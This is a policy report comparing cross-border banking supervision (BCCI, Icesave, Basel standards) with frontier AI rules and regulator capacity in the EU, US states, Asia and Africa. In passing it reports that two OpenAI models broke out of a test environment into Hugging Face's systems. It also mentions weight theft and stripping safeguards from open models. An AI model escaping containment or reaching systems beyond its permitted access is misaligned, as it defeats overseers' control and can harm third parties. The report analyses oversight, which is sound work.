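GAO pointed out that the minimum standards were general, that countries had to apply them capably as well as adopt them, and that supervisors knew too little about one another's practices. It recommended a shared store of information and voluntary peer reviews. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), an article in an American law journal, argued that banks could still avoid regulation through gaps in the standards. Supervisors soon met practical problems, and the Basel Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996), written with a group of offshore supervisors, proposed ways to overcome them.

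### Market access as a sanction

The Committee cannot punish a country that ignores its standards, but the host's right of refusal let its members deny banks from badly supervised countries access to London or New York. When the standards appeared, Zagaris (1992) predicted in *Basle Committee on Banking Supervision Issues New Standards for International Bank Operations* that the pressure would fall mainly on small jurisdictions.

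A host decides whether to apply the sanction by judging whether the home country's regime is "adequate". Hong Kong drafted a checklist, the *Proposed Criteria for Assessing the Home Supervisor's Capabilities*. The criteria included whether the law allowed the home supervisor to oversee its banks globally, share information with hosts and stop its banks from opening in particular places. In practice, according to Jones and Zeitz, "adequate" has come to mean compliance with the Basel framework and other international standards. They describe access to members' markets as a major reason Taiwan and South Korea adopted Basel I in the 1990s.

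A host country that doubts a bank's home supervisor can harm the bank without barring it entirely. It can insist on a subsidiary, which costs the bank much more to run than a branch. A bank can use branches to raise money where it is cheapest and lend it where it earns most, but it cannot move a subsidiary's capital and deposits as freely.

The sanction works only on countries whose banks want to expand abroad and on those that adopt the standards for their reputation. It would not have influenced Ethiopia, whose banks had no plans to expand abroad. It is also strongest before a bank enters a country. Herring points out that once a bank has a licence, most authorities need evidence of serious violations or insolvency to revoke it, and must expect to defend the decision in court. BCCI was already in most major markets when the Committee strengthened the Concordat in 1983.

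A host that checks only which rules a country has adopted may also reward mock compliance. Nigeria, Angola and Vietnam could all have pointed to Basel rules that their supervisors were not enforcing. To judge whether a home supervisor is capable, the host has to look at its inspections and enforcement, which is hard for a host with few staff.

### Icesave: a host that had given up the right to refuse

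Meanwhile, European countries had agreed to give up much of this protection among themselves. In the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, a bank licensed in one country could open branches in all the others. The host country could not keep it out merely because it doubted the home country's supervisor.

Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three big banks, used this right to offer online savings accounts under the name Icesave, in Britain from October 2006 and in the Netherlands from May 2008. Iceland's Financial Supervisory Authority was responsible for the soundness of the whole bank, and Iceland's deposit guarantee fund insured the savers. British and Dutch supervisors had some say over whether the branches held enough ready cash, but they depended on Iceland for information about the bank's loans and capital.

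The two branches attracted more than 340,000 savers, while Iceland had about 320,000 inhabitants. These savers' deposits came to about €6.7 billion, roughly half of Iceland's annual output. The Icelandic authority had a few dozen staff, who also supervised the other banks, insurers, pension funds and securities markets. By 2008 the three big banks' combined assets were around ten times the country's annual output.

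Unlike Luxembourg with BCCI, the Icelandic authority had the bank's head office and main records within reach. A commission appointed by Iceland's parliament reported in 2010 that the authority lacked the staff and experience to keep up with the banks' growth and had been too hesitant to use its powers. The three banks had financed purchases of their own shares on a large scale. A bank's own shares lose their value when it gets into trouble, so capital financed in this way absorbs no losses. The commission estimated that more than a quarter of the banks' capital was of this kind in mid-2008, when Landsbanki was reporting a capital ratio above 10%.

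In 2008 the British supervisor pressed Landsbanki to move Icesave into a British subsidiary, but the two had not agreed on terms when the bank failed. Iceland's supervisor took control of Landsbanki on 7 October. The government moved domestic deposits to a new bank and left foreign deposits in the old one. Icesave customers could claim a minimum of about €20,900 each from Iceland's deposit guarantee fund, which held a tiny fraction of the money needed to pay them.

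Britain and the Netherlands paid their savers instead, Britain in full and the Netherlands up to €100,000 each. They then asked Iceland to reimburse them for the guaranteed minimum. Icelandic voters rejected the repayment terms in referendums in 2010 and 2011. In January 2013 the court of the European Free Trade Association ruled that Iceland had not broken European law, because the rules did not require a state to pay from its own budget when its guarantee fund could not cope with a systemic crisis. An emergency law had put depositors ahead of other creditors, so by early 2016 Landsbanki's remaining assets had repaid the British and Dutch deposit claims, while bondholders and other lenders took heavy losses.

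Landsbanki also owned a separate British bank, Heritable, which failed in the same week. Heritable had its own British licence, so the British authorities could transfer its savings accounts to another bank within days. Local supervision did not prevent the failure, but there was no dispute over which country was responsible for Heritable's savers. The Turner Review, which the British supervisor published in 2009, recommended that host countries gain more power to require subsidiaries or to limit deposit-taking by branches.

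### Does banking business move towards weaker rules?

BCCI and Icesave are two extreme cases. Three statistical studies test whether regulatory arbitrage is a general pattern.

*Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) examined bank lending from 26 source countries to about 120 recipient countries in the years before the global financial crisis. It compared each pair of countries on measures such as capital rules, restrictions on bank activities and the strength of supervision. Banks sent more money to countries with fewer regulations than their home country, and this link was significantly stronger when the recipient was a developed country with strong property and creditor rights.

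Luxembourg and Iceland both fit this pattern. They had reliable courts and stable governments, but their bank supervisors could not keep up. A poor country with weak courts is less likely to attract banks, even if its supervisor is weaker still.

*When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play* (Ongena, Popov and Udell, 2013) examines lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries, mostly in central and eastern Europe, and relates the riskiness of the borrowers to the rules in each bank's home country. Banks that faced higher minimum capital requirements and tighter restrictions at home had lower lending standards abroad. The effect was larger where home supervision was less effective, and it did not depend on the host country's own rules. So a country that tightens its rules without being able to supervise its banks' foreign business may shift some of the risk to other countries.

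Karolyi and Taboada (2015) view arbitrage more favourably in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*. They compared 916 cross-border takeovers of banks with 7,297 domestic ones between 1995 and 2012. Buyers tended to come from countries with stricter regulation than the target banks' countries. When a takeover was announced, the target's share price and the combined value of buyer and target rose more if the buyer came from a stricter country. They argue that this looks more like strong banks spreading better practice than like a harmful escape from regulation.

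Share prices are an incomplete test because they measure what shareholders expect to gain. They could also rise if a takeover let a bank run more risk at the expense of depositors or taxpayers. Still, a bank from a strict country that buys one in a lax country remains under its home supervisor's consolidated supervision. BCCI, by contrast, had weak supervision at home and most of its customers elsewhere. The favourable and unfavourable findings may therefore partly come from different situations.

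All three studies find associations, which may not be causal because governments do not set bank rules at random. The studies also rely largely on regulators' answers to World Bank surveys, which describe rules better than enforcement. They cannot show how much business moved because a supervisor was short of staff.

### When low capacity crossed a border

One country's low supervisory capacity harmed others when it was responsible for a bank that did much of its business abroad and the other countries relied on its supervision. They relied on it either because they had agreed to, as in the European Economic Area, or because nobody else would take the job, as with BCCI. Where either condition was missing, the harm mostly stayed within the country. Ethiopia's supervisors oversaw no bank with large numbers of foreign customers. Togo is home to Ecobank, but Ecobank operates mainly through local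 subsidiaries, so supervisors in the countries where it operates have their own powers over the subsidiaries' capital.

A regulator's capacity therefore has to be judged against the firms it supervises. Luxembourg and Iceland were among the richest countries in the world per head, so a scheme that sorted countries by income would have put both in its top tier, but neither had enough supervisors for the banks it had licensed. Firms, including AI developers, can choose where to incorporate, so a country's supervisory workload can grow much faster than its regulator.

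## Which jurisdictions regulate frontier AI, and how their rules and resources differ

Frontier AI has no international standard-setter like the Basel Committee in banking, so national regulators have no common text to adopt, delay or trim. A few governments have written their own rules, mostly since 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine texts: the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, six bills from American states, a set of commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by the developer Anthropic. Under all nine, developers are expected to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce the risks of their models.

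CSIS says the texts are similar because the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on most of them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported a Californian bill that failed in 2024 and then chaired a group drafting the EU code. CSIS adds that voices from the Global South were "conspicuously absent". As with Basel, the rules come from places where the largest firms are based or earn much of their money.

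### Six sets of rules

Most of these laws measure a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The two common thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

| Jurisdiction | Who has the fullest duties | Serious incidents | Largest penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the European Commission designates | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
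| California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ with annual revenue over $500 million | Report within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Same as California | Report within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois | Same as California | Report within 72 hours | Same as New York | Registration from January 2027, safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
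| South Korea | Developers of systems at or above 10²⁶ that also meet tests of how advanced and influential they are | Run a system for monitoring and responding to them | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force since January 2026 |
| China | Providers of public generative AI services that can influence public opinion | General cybersecurity rules apply | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | In force since August 2023 |

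Under the EU's AI Act, providers of almost all general-purpose models have light duties, such as keeping technical documentation and a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

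The act leaves the detail to the voluntary code of practice. Most large Western developers signed its safety chapter in 2025, although Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the act. The code calls for outside evaluation of each model, but CSIS notes that a developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already judged safe or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. The second exception allows for a shortage of experts, even in one of the world's richest markets.

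The three American state laws share much of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, all address catastrophic risk. They define it as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

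Under all three state laws, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. About every three months, it must send state officials a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company.

The law requires a developer to follow its own framework. This is easier for a regulator to enforce than a fixed safety standard, because officials can compare what the company promised with what it did, without having to decide where a danger threshold belongs. The drawback is that the company decides what to promise, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often failed to explain why they had set a threshold where they did.

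Illinois also requires an annual audit by a firm with no financial interest in the developer. Auditors may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report. California and New York both considered compulsory outside checks and dropped them after industry opposition, according to CSIS. New York also weakened the RAISE Act after passing it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, lawmakers cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts, which left $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states had the resources to enforce stricter rules, so their concessions are more like those the EU made to its own banks under Basel III than those of an understaffed regulator.

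South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers above its threshold to manage risks throughout a system's life and to send the results to the science ministry. Foreign companies with large revenues or many Korean users must appoint a local representative whom the ministry can hold accountable. The fines are very small, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

China has no separate tier of rules for frontier developers. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public on the mainland but not research or internal use, so a powerful model that a company uses only in-house falls largely outside them. A provider whose service could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A national standards committee has published voluntary guidance on dangers such as loss of control.

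### Duties that follow the developer

None of the six sets of rules reduces a developer's obligations because its home country has a weak regulator. Three hypothetical companies illustrate what does affect those obligations.

| Developer | Duties in the EU | Largest EU fine | Duties in the three states | Largest state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover of €20 billion, model at 2 × 10²⁶ | Full | €600 million | Full | $1 million to $3 million per violation |
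| Turnover of €300 million, model at 2 × 10²⁶ | Full | €15 million | Basic | None |
| Turnover of €20 billion, model at 5 × 10²⁵ | Full | €600 million | None | None |

The EU bases a company's duties on its model, so a small company with a very large model has the same duties as a much larger company. The American states consider both the model and the company's revenue. For a company that sells more than $1 million an hour, a $1 million state penalty is trivial compared with the EU's fine.

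The basic state duties in the second row are a short report describing each new model, prompt reports of serious incidents and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But all three laws impose civil penalties for breaching these duties only on large developers, so a company with revenue below $500 million that concealed a serious accident would break the law but face no fine under it.

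California's lawmakers granted this relief with the stated aim of tracking the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", though they accepted that such companies might later pose a catastrophic risk too. The law therefore requires the state's technology department to review the definitions every year and to prefer ones that people outside the company can verify. That preference would help any regulator with few specialists, because a revenue figure in audited accounts is far easier to check than a count of training operations.

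Other exemptions depend on the kind of organisation or release. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. The EU exempts providers of free, openly licensed models from most of the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

The thresholds cover few companies. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, in May 2026, three models exceeded 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen lay between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those estimates, the state laws would have applied in full only to xAI and OpenAI. The true numbers are almost certainly higher, since developers seldom publish how much computation they use and newer models tend to use more.

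These laws also apply to foreign companies. New York's act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and the EU's covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market. A developer based in Nairobi would have the same duties in New York as one based in San Francisco. In banking terms, New York and the EU act as host supervisors as well as home supervisors, and their rules apply regardless of whether the developer's home regulator is competent.

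The American state laws allow something like reliance. Officials in California and New York may accept compliance with a federal standard they judge equivalent to the state's incident-reporting rules, and officials in Illinois may do the same for the whole act. No such federal standard is compulsory yet, since a presidential order of June 2026 created only a voluntary arrangement for testing models before release. None of the three states extends this option to another country's rules.

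### Staff and money

The EU has the strongest powers but modest resources to use them. Its AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, had about 125 staff in 2025. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Epoch counts about 18 models above the EU threshold, so the unit had about two people per model.

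The EU's AI Office began by formally requesting documents on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A month earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* on the Chinese business news site Yicai.

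By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be the single point of contact for supervising AI systems on their market. Those authorities will enforce most of the rules on high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring or credit decisions. The EU put one central office in charge of supervising frontier models, so the 27 countries do not each have to find people who can test them.

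New York put its new frontier AI office inside the Department of Financial Services. The office will charge large frontier developers for its running costs, and Illinois will do the same. The charge applies to any large developer that makes a frontier model available in the state, so a country where nobody trains such models could in principle fund a regulator this way. In practice, its market would have to be valuable enough that developers would rather pay than withdraw.

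Some of the best-resourced bodies are not regulators. Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025, but it tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot fine anyone. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also works by agreement, and CSIS reports that CAISI can test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, perhaps a ninth of the British figure. Both countries are rich, so the difference in funding is a matter of choice.

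Kenya was the only founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, formed in November 2024, that was not a high-income country. It joined without an institute of its own. Its contributions to the network's joint testing include checking how models respond in Swahili, which the larger institutes could not easily do. A member with few resources can therefore contribute, but checking a handful of answers in Swahili is a much smaller task than establishing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

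Cai and Guan (2026) report in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, that about 35% of Kenyans use the internet and that the country has around 19 data centres, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States. Rwanda has three data centres. It signed an agreement with the Gates Foundation to spread AI in health care, farming and education, worth $7.5 million, or about what Britain spends on its institute each month.

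Even a well-funded regulator needs access to the model. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models closed to anyone who was not an American citizen. Taken literally, such an order shuts out a foreign regulator's testers, however skilled they are. The EU can threaten to close its market in return, but Rwanda has no comparable threat.

### Laws and guidelines in lower-capacity jurisdictions

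Several governments with much less capacity than the EU have passed general AI laws. Kazakhstan's took effect in January 2026 and Vietnam's in March 2026. Both laws sort AI systems by how risky their use is, as the EU act does. They focus mainly on systems used within the country rather than on how foreign companies train frontier models.

Kazakhstan's law repeats the first three prohibitions in the EU act in much the same terms. It bans systems that manipulate people below the level of awareness, exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social position, or score people by their social behaviour. Vietnam borrowed the EU act's structure more than its wording. Its law requires checks on high-risk systems before use and sets separate duties for suppliers and users.

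A country that copies another jurisdiction's rules can end up applying them first. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Vietnam gave existing systems in health, education and finance until September 2027 to comply, and most others until March 2027. Its ministries may therefore have to supervise high-risk AI before their French or German counterparts do. Rwanda similarly committed to Basel II and III when the IMF and the World Bank advised it to wait.

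Both countries have put a ministry in charge, and Kazakhstan created a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development in 2025. A ministry that also promotes AI has reasons to regulate it leniently. Nigeria's central bank faced a similar conflict because it had to support development as well as stability. Neither law has been in force for a full year, so it is too soon to tell active enforcement from mock compliance.

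India chose guidelines over a statute. The guidelines, published in November 2025, rely on existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer rights, propose a committee to coordinate ministries, and give India's AI Safety Institute an advisory and testing role. This choice does not reflect a lack of capacity in the ordinary sense. India ranks 27th of 195 governments in the Oxford Insights AI readiness index, which Cai and Guan use, while Vietnam ranks 45th.

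Most African governments have a national AI strategy or draft strategy but impose no duties on frontier developers. Rwanda approved the continent's first dedicated AI policy in 2023, Kenya's strategy dates from March 2025, and Ghana's from April 2026. The strategies deal mainly with farming, health, schools and jobs. Ghana's includes $250 million for a national AI development centre and a target of 10,000 senior researchers by 2035, some of whom could later work for a regulator.

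Cai and Guan warn that publishing a strategy doesn't show that a country can govern AI. They describe Kenya's regulatory talent as insufficient and Nigeria's enforcement as weak, and they see a general risk of "many policy documents but weak implementation". Counting AI strategies would therefore be misleading in the same way as counting Basel adoptions.

### How the Fudan report sorts countries

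The Fudan report is the most detailed recent attempt to classify developing countries by their capacity to govern AI. It places each country on two scales. The first is capability, which covers technical infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skilled people, and institutions and regulation. The report rates capability as low, medium or medium-high. Cai and Guan left out a "high" level because no country in the group approaches the United States or China in every area.

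The second scale is orientation, or what a government mainly wants from its AI policy. A government may put development first, adopt outside safety rules, seek independence from foreign technology, or work mainly through regional bodies. The researchers judge orientation from strategies, draft laws, budgets and partnerships. They then check the results of the two scales against each other and allow for mixed cases. The combinations produce four types.

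| Type | Typical approach | Examples, with rank in the readiness index |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Treats AI as a tool for farming, health, education and public services | Kenya 68, Nigeria 70, Rwanda 74, Ghana 78 |
| Rule-balancing | Keeps options open through non-binding regional guidance | Thailand 34, Vietnam 45, Indonesia 46 |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Builds its own computing capacity and rules | Saudi Arabia 15, Brazil 22, India 27, South Africa 65, Mexico 77 |
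| External-embedding | Takes templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Uruguay 55, Costa Rica 79, Cambodia 118 |

The classification helps explain why countries with similar means make different choices, as Cai and Guan intended, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which countries should have lighter duties. Uruguay is in the type with the weakest capability but ranks above South Africa and Mexico, which are in the strongest. Vietnam is in the group that prefers non-binding guidance although it has passed a binding law. The report also counts the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as part of the Global South despite their wealth.

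The report's country table also doesn't show how many people could examine a developer's evidence. It gives ranks for readiness and innovation, internet use, the number of data centres and the date of the first AI strategy. Luxembourg would have scored well on a similar table for banking when it was supervising BCCI. Singapore, which ranks seventh in readiness, has about 110 AI researchers for every 100,000 inhabitants. That figure is closer to what a regulator needs, though researchers in company laboratories are not inspectors.

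### Do safety rules burden these countries or help them?

Cai and Guan argue that if a country with little AI industry adopts strict rules like the EU's too early, its firms pay for compliance before they have much to sell, and its officials spend scarce time on the wrong risks. For most governments in the Global South, they write, farm warning systems, public health and digital identity matter more than catastrophic risks from frontier models. They recommend that countries with limited capacity phase in their rules.

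The argument that regulation hampers local innovation is strong against copying the EU's rules for high-risk uses, which fall on local hospitals, banks and software firms. It applies much less to rules for frontier developers, including those in the same act. If Kenya adopted California's thresholds, no Kenyan company would have any obligations, because none trains models on that scale or comes near $500 million in revenue from AI. The burden would fall on the Kenyan officials who had to read the frameworks and incident reports, and on foreign developers, most of which already write them for other governments.

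Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue the opposite in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, published by the Brookings Institution. They maintain that poorer countries have more to lose from failures and fewer means to recover, and that people and investors adopt technology they trust. Their best example is a 2022 ransomware attack in Costa Rica that hit more than 20 government agencies and cost about 2.4% of a year's output. AI that makes such attacks easier would hurt countries with weak defences most.

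Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of their output in 2021, or $4.12 billion. Both figures cannot be right, because the continent's output that year was around $2.7 trillion, and $4.12 billion is only about 0.15% of that. They also blame the failure of the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never produced power, on ignoring local risks. Corruption and the fall of the Marcos government also contributed.

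M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile payment service, is cited as a success whose security and institutional backing reassured users, but it supports both sides of the debate over whether standards should vary with regulatory capacity. Kenya's central bank allowed the service to start in 2007 after reviewing its risks, without a specific law. It required from the start that customers' money be held in a trust account at commercial banks, and left other rules until it understood the business better. Detailed regulations for payment services followed in 2014, once millions of people were using M-PESA.

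Cai and Guan object mainly to compliance costs for firms, while Wiaterek and colleagues want governments to invest in their own ability to understand and withstand AI risks, so a country could accept both positions by sparing small firms those costs and training its officials. Neither publication measures what happened to adoption or investment after a low-capacity country introduced safety rules, and the laws in Kazakhstan and Vietnam are too recent to provide that evidence.

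## How a gap in frontier AI oversight could cross borders

Most harm from weak AI oversight will probably stay in the country responsible for that oversight, as harm from weak banking oversight usually does. For example, a hospital that buys a faulty diagnostic system harms its own patients. Harm from frontier models is harder to contain because developers often deploy a model far from where they built it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the harm may fall on people in other countries.

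*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that a regulatory gap in any single country could grow into a global risk. It calls this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. The claim is too broad, since the effects of a gap in one country must have a way to reach people in others. A developer could move to a country with weak oversight, rent computers there, publish a model from there or have a model stolen there. Misuse and accidents could also go unreported.

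### A developer moves its headquarters

If a Californian developer moved its headquarters to a country with no rules on frontier models, it would escape very little regulation unless it also gave up its customers in California, New York and the EU, because the laws there cover models from abroad. Older Californian AI laws work the same way, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). One covers AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users, wherever the company is registered.

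*AI regulation*, a legal analysis of competition between regulators, describes how cross-border rules usually develop. A government regulates local conduct, companies either comply or look for a way around the rules, and the government then either tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders. The EU and the American states applied their rules across borders from the start, so AI companies have much less to gain from relocating than BCCI, which could choose its supervisor by choosing its legal seat.

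The main gap concerns models that a company does not sell. If a relocated developer did all its work abroad and used a powerful model only in-house, neither the EU's law nor New York's would cover it. Only the new home country's regulator would have authority over the developer, so that regulator's capacity would matter a great deal. Models can cause harm even when used only in-house, as when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in 2026.

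There is little evidence that developers move to escape safety laws. Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, after the US Treasury questioned an American fund's investment in it. But that case concerned investment rules rather than safety laws, and Singapore has a capable government.

### A foreign developer rents a data centre

A developer can train or run a model in a country without having an office there, as long as a data centre has enough chips and its operator is willing to rent them out. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, explains that governments increasingly see hosting such data centres as a source of power over AI, because a state can set conditions for what happens on its territory. But a host country with few specialists may never use that power.

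The best evidence for this channel comes from American export controls on China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but renting the same chips in another country remained legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

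BIS first closed a different gap in November 2023, when it began requiring exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the company is in a third country. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates the requirement. Quartz (2026) reported that the question behind the guidance was whether Chinese AI companies operating in places such as Malaysia had obtained such chips.

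A new rule on renting chips took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting round export controls through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

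Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. With the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, the limit equals 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full speed, those chips would need about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than four years to reach the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. Real clusters run well below full speed, so they would take longer. A Chinese company that stayed under the limit could still run a model or adapt an existing one, but it could hardly train a frontier model at a single site. The limit also counts data centres together if they are networked to operate as one, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between them.

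The rule shows that a model's hardware can be in a different country from whoever controls the model. For example, a Chinese developer could rent 1,000 H100s (about 16 million units) in Malaysia from a Singaporean operator and offer its model to users in Indonesia.

| Part of the arrangement | Country | What its government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Building and servers | Malaysia | Inspect the site, set conditions or close it |
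| Data centre operator | Singapore | Make the company identify its customers and keep records |
| Chip designer | United States | Refuse an export licence |
| Developer | China | Regulate the company, although China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover only public services on the mainland |
| Users | Indonesia | Block the service |

Only Malaysia's regulator can enter the building, but four other governments have some power over the arrangement. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research that divides control of computing power into three levels: where the machines are, the nationality of the company providing the service, and the nationality of the chip vendor. A host country that cannot supervise its data centres therefore leaves a dangerous gap only if the governments at the other two levels also fail to act.

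The other government is often that of the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, and 56% by value among projects linked to AI. The paper also cites an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Applying the 48% share to the remaining 46% of capacity and adding the 54% puts about 76% of the world's capacity within reach of American law.

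That total is very rough because it treats money invested as a measure of computing power, the data end in 2024, and the researchers found no operator for projects worth 36% of the total. A legal claim is also weaker than control, which depends on enforcement and companies' cooperation. But the figures are still evidence that American regulators could require data centre operators to keep records and check what developers report, even in countries whose own regulators could not.

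The chip rule also shows how a powerful country may treat weaker ones. It requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Singapore's inclusion shows that regulatory capacity was not the test. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence requirements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes another proposal, which would certify countries against safety standards and restrict trade with those that fail.

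Under the rule, whether a customer needs a licence depends on its nationality, not on what its model can do. Above the threshold, a Chinese company with excellent safety tests needs a licence, while a French company that has run no safety tests doesn't. The rule is evidence that developers rent computers abroad and that a distant government can intervene, but not that anyone has trained a dangerous model this way.

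### Thieves copy the weights

To run a model in a data centre, an operator has to load the model's weights onto the servers there. A thief could copy the weights by breaking into the network or bribing an employee. One copy is enough, and running the model takes far less computing power than training it.

Insiders and customers have leaked model weights before. In 2023, outsiders posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of one of its models. Neither leak had much to do with a weak regulator. Public cases are a poor guide to how often weights are stolen, because companies have good reasons to keep thefts quiet.

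Authorities in the country hosting a data center can inspect the building and prosecute anyone who steals model weights from it. But the developer decides where its weights go, so a regulator in the developer's home country or main market can require it to apply the same security at every site, or to keep its best models out of sites that fall short. Restricting where models run is technically practical. *Beyond Training* reports that Anthropic already lets customers confine processing to the United States and that Google offers controls by region, though these are customer options, not safety requirements.

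The United States briefly planned to directly regulate where model weights could be held. A January 2025 rule, summarised by JD Supra (2025), put export controls on the most capable models whose weights were not public and set basic security duties for data centres with a standing approval to receive chips. In May 2025 the government announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

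Conflicts that no AI regulator controls can also affect foreign data centres. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) describes how attacks on large data centres in the Gulf during hostilities in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that were not involved in the fighting. That harm came from dependence on a few sites, and better model testing would not have prevented it.

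### A developer publishes the weights

For an open-weight release to become a cross-border danger, a developer has to train a model with dangerous abilities and publish its weights from a country that requires no tests before release. People elsewhere can then download the weights, which they would otherwise have to steal, and remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

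Developers often release open-weight models, but mostly from countries with plenty of regulatory capacity. Stauffacher mentions several leading Chinese models and Apertus, which two Swiss universities published in full, including the training data. For now, the risk from open-weight releases depends mainly on what governments such as those of China and the United States allow, and much less on what governments with few staff allow.

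Countries without frontier developers could still be a source of risk. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, warn that developers in the Global South could fine-tune a powerful open model into a more dangerous one. Fine-tuning costs so little that a regulator of any size would struggle to notice it. It is more practical to act before the original release, so the most important regulator is the one in the jurisdiction where the original developer trains or publishes the model.

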